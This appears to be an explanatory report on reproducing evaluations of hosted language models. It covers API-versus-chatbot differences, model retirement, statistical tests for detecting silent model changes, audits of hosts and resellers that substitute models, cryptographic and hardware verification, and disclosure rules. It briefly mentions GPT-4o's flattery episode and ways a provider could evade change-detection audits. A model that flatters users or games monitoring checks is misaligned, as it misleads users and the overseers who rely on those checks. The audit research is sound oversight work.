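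A series of snapshots can make an evaluation repeatable and still test how agents handle changes to the web. Suppose an evaluator saves the same sites in March and June, updates the correct answers, and runs two agents on both sets. Agent A scores 70% on the March pages and 60% on the June pages, while agent B scores 68% and 67%. B handled the changes better, and anyone with the same agents can rerun all four tests later. Live runs on each date would have problems that snapshots avoid, such as blocked visits.

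*LENS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to test search in a growing document collection. It pairs question sets of increasing size with matching snapshots of the collection, so every system is tested on the same questions and documents at each stage. TimeWarp applies the idea to page design and keeps the content fixed. Each makes one kind of change repeatable, but neither covers everything that changes on the web.

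### Can an API test stand in for a website?

Even a perfect snapshot can give a misleading result if researchers test a different product from the one people use. The August 2026 comparison of the ChatGPT website and the API by Encarnación and colleagues, described earlier, drew its questions from two benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. The researchers asked each question three times in each of four conditions:

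| Benchmark | Search | Accuracy through the API | Accuracy on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API did better with search off and the website did better with search on. An evaluator therefore can't correct an API score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The BBQ differences between the API and the website were small enough to be due to chance.

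Some disagreement between API and website answers is ordinary variation. With search off, two API answers to the same SafetyBench question differed 4.3% of the time, and two website answers differed 8.2% of the time. An API answer differed from a website answer 10.3% of the time, so switching between the API and the website added a little disagreement beyond the usual variation.

The model refused to answer only six times, on four questions, and it never refused the same question in all three runs of a condition. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. That is true for a determined user, but six refusals on multiple-choice questions about bias are weak evidence of how the model handles requests for dangerous information. They do show that a refusal can look consistent in a single run when it isn't.

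An evaluation run only through an API supports conclusions only about the API. To make claims about a chatbot, evaluators need to test its website several times, with search set as users have it. This takes more work. The researchers had to automate browser sessions and space out their requests, and they want developers or governments to provide stable test access. They also warn about the draft guidelines for benchmark tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released in January 2026, which will miss differences between the API and the chatbot if they rely on API access and accuracy.

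Their own test would be hard to repeat exactly. They collected all the answers within a week to limit drift, but the API name they used, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, looks like an alias that could later point to a different model.

### Studies that outlive their models

Scientists who use a hosted model as a research instrument have a more serious problem, because the provider can withdraw it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits its authors' earlier comparison of 15 hosted models, which they measured between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The first group of models became unavailable on 16 June and a second on 15 July. By 17 August, ten of the 15 were gone.

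When one company retires its models, a large share of a field can be affected. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine, in which about 66% of the models evaluated were OpenAI's. Whether other researchers can rerun much of this work therefore depends on when OpenAI retires its models. Reporting the prompts and the date of access does not help if the model no longer exists.

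But many studies are impossible to repeat for more ordinary reasons, such as missing details. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined published software-engineering studies and could attempt to reproduce only five, leaving 64 "in a non-reproducible state". Eight studies did not name their model beyond terms such as "ChatGPT". Only a third reported the temperature, and 16% reported other sampling settings. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to language models. Reporting the model and its settings takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious place to start.

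Replications also have to be finished before the models they use are retired. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study of how well models fix faulty programs. Two of its research questions took more than 3,000 requests, and every run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to finish before Anthropic deprecated the model. The success rates compared sometimes differed by only a few percentage points, so its authors call for stronger statistics in such studies.

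The most useful precaution is to save every raw output. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) stores every model response with its prompt, so others can recalculate every reported number without contacting a provider. It also records which version each model alias pointed to and confirms that no alias changed version during the study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* advises researchers to treat raw outputs as the main product of a study, date every measurement, and present a ranking of models as a record of one period.

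Saved outputs let others check the calculations, correct wrong labels and try a different analysis. They can't show whether the model would have answered differently on another day, unless the researchers ran it several times while it was still available. A good report would therefore include the full outputs of repeated runs and the settings that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for. It would also give the model's retirement date, if known, and state which parts of the study outsiders can still rerun.

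### Would open weights solve the problem?

Researchers can avoid losing access to a model when it is retired by using an open-weight model and keeping their own copy, which no provider can withdraw or change. With the same hardware and software, the deterministic modes described earlier can reproduce the model's text exactly. Using the same model through a hosted service gives much less protection, since the service can stop offering it or change its settings.

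The main objection to using an open model is that it may not represent the systems people use. A study of what ChatGPT tells patients can't switch to another model, because the question is about ChatGPT. Even a model with identical weights would lack ChatGPT's system prompt, search and safety filters. Open models can also differ in capability. On OWE-Bench, models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, companies known for publishing weights, scored between 11.8% and 13.6%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%.

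The gap depends on the task, however. Zhu and colleagues found that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 85.1% of a set of telephone-company support tasks, compared with 79.9% for GPT-5-mini and 35.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, both closed models. These models are older, but the results show that a closed model isn't always the stronger choice.

Which model researchers should use depends on what they want to claim. If they want to show that a method for classifying speeches works, an open model is usually better, because others can test the method on it for years. If they want to describe what a popular chatbot did in June, they need that chatbot and a dated record. Running an open model on the same questions also gives later teams an unchanged model for comparison. If a later team gets the same result from the open model but a different one from the chatbot, its own procedure probably didn't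 cause the difference.

### How to put a margin of error on repeated runs

A repeated result will rarely match the original exactly, so both reports need a standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary by chance. For tests with several runs per task, the usual method is to average the runs within each task first and then calculate

SE = *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the task averages. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

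Suppose an agent attempts 25 tasks ten times each. It succeeds every time on five tasks, nine times on each of another five, six times on each of five more, three times on each of the next five and twice on each of the last five. Its average success rate is 60%. The standard deviation of the 25 task averages is 32.3 percentage points, so the standard error is 32.3 / √25 = 6.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 73%.

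Treating the 250 attempts as independent tests would give a standard error of only 3.1 points, which is too small because ten attempts at one task are weak evidence of how the agent would do on other tasks. Running each task more times can't make up for having few tasks. Cole and colleagues also found that scores in OWE-Bench varied far more between tasks than between the eight runs of each task.

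A team that wants to know whether the agent has changed since March needs a different standard error. It will rerun the same 25 tasks, so the differences between tasks cancel out and only the variation between runs matters. If *p*ᵢ is the success rate on task *i*, the standard error for ten runs per task is

SE = (1/25) √( Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / 9 ) = 2.5 points

If the June results vary by about as much, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.5 × √2 = 3.5 points. The score would have to move by about 7 points for the team to be reasonably confident that something had changed, so a fall from 60% to 56% could easily be chance.

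Comparing two systems on the same tasks also makes differences easier to detect. In OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 10.4 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Compared task by task, the interval for that lead was 3.7 to 17.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the intervals for the two systems' scores overlap (46.2–63.0% for Fable and 36.5–51.9% for Astra).

A complete result for the agent with 25 tasks fits on one line. It gives the score (60%), the standard error (6.5 points across tasks and 2.5 points across runs), the number of tasks and runs (25 tasks with ten runs each), the snapshot identifier, the search setting and the dates of the runs.

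## How can outsiders tell that a served model has changed?

A benchmark score like the agent's in the last example detects change poorly because each task yields only a pass or a fail. Outsiders can do better by collecting the model's outputs on two dates and testing whether their distributions differ by more than the system's ordinary noise.

Such a test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model has not changed. If the p-value falls below a preset limit, often 5%, the tester reports a change. A stricter limit reduces false alarms, which are reports of changes that did not happen, but it also reduces the test's power, which is the share of real changes it detects. This trade-off matters most for frequent checks, since hourly tests of an unchanged model with a 5% limit would produce about 438 false alarms a year (0.05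 × 8,760).

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text a service returns. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same service on an earlier date. In the main experiments, models continued Wikipedia fragments from 25 prompts, at a temperature of 1 and with up to 50 tokens per answer.

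The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

distance = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If pairs of answers match in 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same sample or different ones, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If pairs from different samples match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether 6 is more than noise, a program can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recompute the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original distance.

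Counting positions is crude, but it detected more changes from small samples than the four other measures the researchers tried. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against models with watermarked text or quantised weights (stored with fewer digits to save memory). But each check needs about 250 answers from the service, so although a single check is affordable, repeating it every hour is expensive.

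### Comparing probabilities

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record these numbers. Rounding on the servers makes them vary slightly, so the researchers repeat the request, average each token's log probability for each date and compare the averages:

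*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s averages on the two dates, and *n* is the number of different tokens in the responses. An invented example with two tokens and four requests on each date shows how the test works:

| | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| March | −0.70, −0.71, −0.69, −0.70 | −1.50, −1.48, −1.52, −1.50 |
| June | −0.74, −0.75, −0.73, −0.74 | −1.42, −1.40, −1.44, −1.42 |
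| Difference between averages | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The result is *S* = (0.04 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.06. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the true division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.06, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. This is below 5%, so the tester reports a change.

In the example, the probability that the model starts with "Hello" fell slightly, from 49.7% to 47.7%. A tester who saw only the words the model chose would need roughly 10,000 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

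The main limitation is access. OpenRouter is a gateway to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers, and each pairing of model and provider is a separate endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 reachable endpoints, and only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also get worse, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there more expensive.

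### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, describes a way to detect small changes from output tokens alone. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first word.

The softmax formula explains why ties are useful. At temperature *T*, a lead of *d* in the scores gives odds of *e*^(*d*/*T*) to 1. If *T* is 0.01 and two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. An update that raises one score by 0.02 changes the odds to *e*², or 7.4 to 1, so that token appears 88% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, where the top token leads by 1, the odds stay at about *e*¹⁰⁰ to 1 after the update, and in practice the answer never changes. The researchers prove more generally that as the temperature approaches 0, sensitivity to almost any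 small change grows without limit for tied prompts and shrinks to nothing for the rest.

Exact ties should be almost impossible, but limited precision and server noise make them common in practice. To find them, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of the 131 OpenRouter endpoints they searched. This search would find nothing on a fully deterministic server, but testers would hardly need it there, because any difference between two answers to the same request would reveal a change.

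The researchers then sample each border input 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. Suppose an input gives "yes" and "no" equally often. If three matching answers counted as a change, that input would raise a false alarm in 25% of checks (2 × 0.5³). Requiring three matching answers from each of five such inputs would reduce false alarms to about 0.1% of checks (0.25⁵), but it would miss changes that break only some of the ties. The researchers therefore average the shift in answer frequencies over the five inputs.

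### How small a change can these tests detect?

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to compare the methods. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, some barely different from the original and others badly damaged. The alterations include fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, with one training step per example, and a lighter form of fine-tuning called LoRA. Others add random noise to the weights or delete between 0.1% and 100% of them.

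The table gives results for 290 altered versions of five small models. AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a full test with ten samples of each prompt from each side of the comparison, based on the token counts and GPT-4.1 prices in Chauvin and colleagues' paper.

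| Method | AUC | Cost of one full test |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after one short prompt | 0.915 | $0.0003 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $0.75 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $0.33 |

Monitoring a model by collecting one sample an hour and comparing recent samples with earlier ones would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 a year with Model Equality Testing.

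In a later test on nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.90 at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. For the same money, Model Equality Testing reached 0.61, even at temperature 0, which suited it better. Border inputs detected the smallest fine-tuning change, a single step on a single example, with an AUC of 0.87. At that AUC, an unchanged model would still look more suspicious than the edited one about 13% of the time. LoRA was harder to detect because its updates are much smaller. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

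All of these models had 9 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over exactly to the largest commercial ones.

### What monitoring of live services found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Such a strict rule would have missed smaller changes.

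Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can change how it runs these models, even though customers might expect them to be the most stable. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The border-input study followed 53 cheaper endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The sample is too small and too different to show that changes have become more common. One of the eight matched a public changelog entry. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights.

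### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm normally comes without an explanation like that changelog entry. New weights, a new system prompt and a different type of GPU can all shift the same numbers. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

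An alarm also does not show whether users will notice the change. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on a programming test and found only a moderate relationship (*R*² = 0.39). Teams need a regression test to find out whether their own application has suffered.

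Such a test can also miss a real change. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the token that ends a text more likely, which would barely affect the first token. It could also recognise requests that contain only "x" and treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test designed to avoid such recognisable patterns, but the tester must run an authentic copy of the model.

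Comparing a model's outputs in June with its outputs in March cannot show that the March version was the advertised one. If the host had served a cheaper model from the first day, the comparison would find no change. To detect that substitution, the tester needs a trusted reference from outside the host.

### Does a host serve the model it sells?

Outsiders can check a served open-weight model by comparing its outputs with those of the published weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models this way, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every endpoint run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company. Each audit cost less than $1.

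Differences between hosts can also affect what a model does. Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared how several companies' versions of the model used tools. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that some were only 61–72% similar to the reference version.

Outsiders can check a service that resells a closed model by comparing it with the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries that the developers do not serve. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a method that identifies models by their answers to special prompts, and 11 failed the test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash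 scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services.

Zhang and colleagues caution that lower accuracy shows that a service does not reproduce the official one, but not why. They also treat a match with another model's answers as evidence of substitution, but not proof. Either way, the problem is serious for research, because a paper that reports results for GPT-5 may describe some other system.

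A more recent test covers current models and costs very little. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service five simple multiple-choice questions, such as to pick a number at random, 50 times each. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. The researchers compare them with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service and calculate a p-value *p*ⱼ for each of the five questions. They combine these into

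*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ)]

and convert *T* back into a single p-value. The formula gives most weight to strong evidence from any one question. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005.

The researchers substituted each of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for every other one. The test clearly distinguished nearly all the substitutes from the real model. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, and it was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each. In simulations where a service secretly sent half its requests to another model, the method estimated that share to within about 6 percentage points.

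However, changed settings can look like a changed model. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the researchers made large changes to its instructions, such as adding a persona, even though it was the right model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually passed after minor changes. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to question a reseller, but not enough to accuse it of selling a fake.

### Recomputing the answer

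Stronger evidence comes from checking the calculation itself. If the weights are public, an outsider can run them on the same request. An exact match is too much to expect because of rounding, so Karvonen and colleagues allow for small differences. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the checker use the same seed, which adds the same random numbers to the tokens' scores. The checker feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates for every token

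gap = (score of the token the checker would have chosen) − (score of the provider's token)

Both scores include the random numbers. Typically, more than 98% of tokens match, and each matching token has a gap of zero. Rounding produces a few small gaps, while a wrong model or setting produces more and larger ones. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the average from runs on trusted machines.

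The method almost perfectly detected weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard version of the method could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the trusted runs came from a mixture of GPU types, because ordinary differences between the machines were as large as the effect of the temperature change.

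A model can check a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one. Outsiders can check an open-weight model's output without the provider's help by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the need for a seed. For closed models, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights can run the check.

### Signatures from secure hardware

Hardware attestation lets a customer check a signature instead of repeating the model's computation. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. When a program loads there, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. A customer who knows the correct hash for the promised software and weights can then verify the signature and compare the hashes.

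*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. The provider also has to use suitable chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that attestation depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That is a practical obstacle for a company such as Anthropic, which has served the same models on several types of hardware, as the faults of 2025 showed.

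### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that identifies the exact weights, as a hash identifies a file. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from that request.

These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. For example, a customer can check a claim that two large matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C* by choosing a random list of numbers *r* and testing whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. This avoids multiplying the matrices, and a wrong *C* almost always fails the test. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks that also keep the weights secret.

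Customers can check a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues collected these figures:

| Proof system | Model | Hardware | Speed of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Ordinary processors | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Ordinary processors | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
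| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second |

Attestable's reported speed is about 20 times zkLLM's, and on a larger model. This is a sign of fast progress, although the speeds are not strictly comparable because the systems differ in security and hardware. Attestable's figure is also for one request at a time, whereas commercial servers handle many at once.

Song's more basic objection is that most full proofs cover a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, which can give different answers from the floating-point version that customers use.

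Proving only a random sample of the steps takes less time. In a test on the small model TinyLlama, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduced the time to 22% of that for a full proof, but the sample had only an 11% chance of including a single faulty step. Sampling is much better at catching widespread cheating. If half of all steps are wrong, ten random checks will miss the problem only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

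Song's system checks a sample of a closed model's floating-point calculations while keeping the weights and system prompts secret. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 10 milliseconds. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The system would therefore catch a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that skips only selected parts of the computation. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from 50% to 10% would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

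Any such scheme works only if the provider publishes the commitment and pays for the proofs. Song's proofs also do not show whether the information returned by outside tools is true. For the investor's question about dividends, a valid proof could confirm which model wrote the June answer, but not whether the search had found the company's announcement or a careless news article.

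## What must providers disclose about changes, and what do they disclose?

Outsiders would depend less on such tests if providers announced every change that affects their models' answers. To see how close the industry comes to this, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and the conditions for outside testing. They also asked four questions about each of seven hosts, which are companies that run models, often from several developers, for customers.

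The nine providers publish a lot about new models, but very little that connects a published test result to the system customers are using:

| What the provider offers | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
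| A central list showing which snapshot each alias now uses | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that point out safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to the evaluation of that exact version | 0 of 9 |
| The name of the snapshot behind the public chatbot | 0 of the 7 with a chatbot |

OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta got the fewest, 8. These totals are less useful than the individual answers, because a provider can earn up to three points for a number, such as the days of notice it gives before retiring a model, but only one for naming the version that went through a safety evaluation.

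One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score, but nobody scored the providers independently a second time. A second scorer would matter more for questions of judgment, such as whether a contract would prevent outside testing, than for simple questions, such as whether a changelog exists. A low score shows only that the rater could not find public evidence. Meta's API, for example, was in preview or had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

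### One name, ten releases

A model's name can be a poor record of what produced an answer. Over 19 months, DeepSeek served ten documented releases through its API under the same name, deepseek-chat. It listed them in its public release notes, so the updates were not strictly silent. But a researcher would need the date of each request, as well as the model name, to look up which version answered it.

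Other companies also warn customers that the same model name can later refer to a different version. Google states in its documentation that its automatically updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model. Groq, which hosts models, redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer versions. Developers who read these notices know that a model may change, but they still need to know when it changed and which version they now have.

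Pinning a snapshot avoids this problem until the snapshot is retired, and the date can depend on which company serves it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it on Bedrock until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Amazon kept serving it until August 2026. A team that needed more time to finish a study could have switched to Amazon.

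Switching suppliers can change the answers, though. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Hosts may also store a model's weights in different number formats. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format, and none of the other five hosts publishes equivalent information. Since Together AI can publish the format for each model, there is no obvious technical reason the others can't.

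### Which version passed the safety tests?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers send requests to dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which snapshots OpenAI tested. If OpenAI later releases another GPT-5 snapshot, a customer can't tell from the card whether the published results apply to the old one, the new one or both.

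Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which developers can call by name. However, some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to judge danger, but it means some of the numbers do not describe the public model.

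Even when an API response gives the snapshot's exact identifier, customers can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and safety filters match those in the evaluation. The proofs and hardware signatures described earlier could provide evidence that the weights and software match, but none of the nine providers offers it.

Replicate, one of the hosts, partly solves this problem by labeling each version of a model with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash in March can therefore request the same version in June. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the requested version, but no longer has to guess whether the name now refers to a different one. Developers of closed models could do the same, because publishing a hash of the weights would not reveal the weights.

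The lack of information about chatbots is a bigger problem for the public. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses at a given time, and only Mistral includes changes to its chatbot in its developer changelog. A regulator who finds a fault while using a chatbot's website therefore can't tell whether the same fault affects companies that use the provider's API.

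### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders could fill in some of this missing information with their own tests, but Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms forbid use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

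Those broader clauses have not stopped ordinary research, since academics regularly publish tests of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The risk is greater for testers who also build models. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Providers have a fair commercial reason for such clauses, because a rival could use a model's answers to improve its own model. But when the wording is vague, a small research group may avoid a legitimate test rather than pay a lawyer to interpret the clause.

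Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing done for research, auditing or public oversight. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. A provider that knows about a test in advance could treat the tester's requests differently. Notifying the provider after the test would avoid this.

### Three triggers for disclosure

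Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **A capability trigger** applies when scores on a set of benchmarks move by more than a fixed amount, when refusals change significantly, or when a dangerous ability appears for the first time. The provider then has to repeat its full safety evaluation.
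- **A drift trigger** applies when answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a fixed amount under the same model name. The provider has to update its documentation.
- **A component trigger** applies when the provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, safety filters, retrieval, routing, tools or the computing time allowed for each answer. The provider has to log and disclose the change within a set period.

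Applying the triggers to cases from earlier sections shows where each would help:

| Case | Trigger that fits best | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's code formatting, June 2023 | Capability | A full safety evaluation for a fault that a short filter could fix |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Drift | An update to the documentation, if the prompts gave the model a chance to flatter |
| Misdirected Claude requests, August 2025 | Component | A notice of the change in traffic on 29 August, but not of the bug it made worse |
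| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Component | A dated notice of the new instruction |

The component trigger would probably be the most useful to customers. Someone whose results got worse on 16 April could have seen that Anthropic had changed the system prompt that day, and tested that explanation first. It is also simple, since nobody has to decide how large an effect must be to require disclosure. But it depends on honest reporting, because outsiders usually can't see a system prompt or routing rule. It also can't reveal a bug the provider hasn't noticed, so customers would still need a correction notice with dates and the share of requests affected.

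For the other two triggers, someone must choose the prompts and set the limits, and Abraham and Bucknall leave those decisions to regulators and negotiation. The decisions could determine what customers learn. In 2023, for example, GPT-3.5's score on medical questions barely moved, but many of its answers changed. That update would probably not have set off a capability trigger, but it could have set off a drift trigger.

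Providers who know the prompts in a fixed test could also game it by keeping those answers stable while others change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they accept that this would not stop gaming entirely. Scores on different prompts can't be compared, so after each rotation the tester would have to run both the old and the new version on the new prompts, which is possible only while the old version is still available.

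A provider could also split one large change into ten small ones, each below the limit, unless it had to compare every version with a fixed older one. The burden would be heaviest for a company that updates as often as Cursor did. Running a set of prompts on 33 versions a week costs a provider little, but staff would also have to interpret the results and write up any version that crossed the limit.

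### Reasons for keeping changes private

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost of compliance, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of freedom to make changes without announcing them. Security is another reason for caution, because explaining exactly how a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons has changed also helps people who want to get around it. Routing rules and system prompts can also be commercially valuable, because they may show competitors how a company controls its costs.

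These are good reasons to withhold the details of a change, but weaker reasons to withhold its date. A provider could publish a hash of its system prompt, so customers would know when the prompt changed without seeing any of it. It could give the full text to a regulator in confidence. It could report an urgent security fix a few days after making it.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, takes a view closer to the industry's. It argues that frequent updates are a normal part of building AI systems, and that companies may stop improving their products if too many updates create new legal duties. This is a serious objection to rules that require a new assessment before a change, but it is much less persuasive against a rule that only requires a dated notice afterwards. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the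 series that includes the paper, although the author is solely responsible for its conclusions.

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

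The European Commission's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

Article 12 does not specifically mention model versions, system prompts or retrieved pages. A company could record when its software ranked each applicant and the rank it gave, but not the prompt it used. A regulator might decide that this record isn't traceable enough, but the company can't tell from the article alone. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short for some disputes. An applicant who challenges a rejection after eight months might find that the company has already deleted the log.

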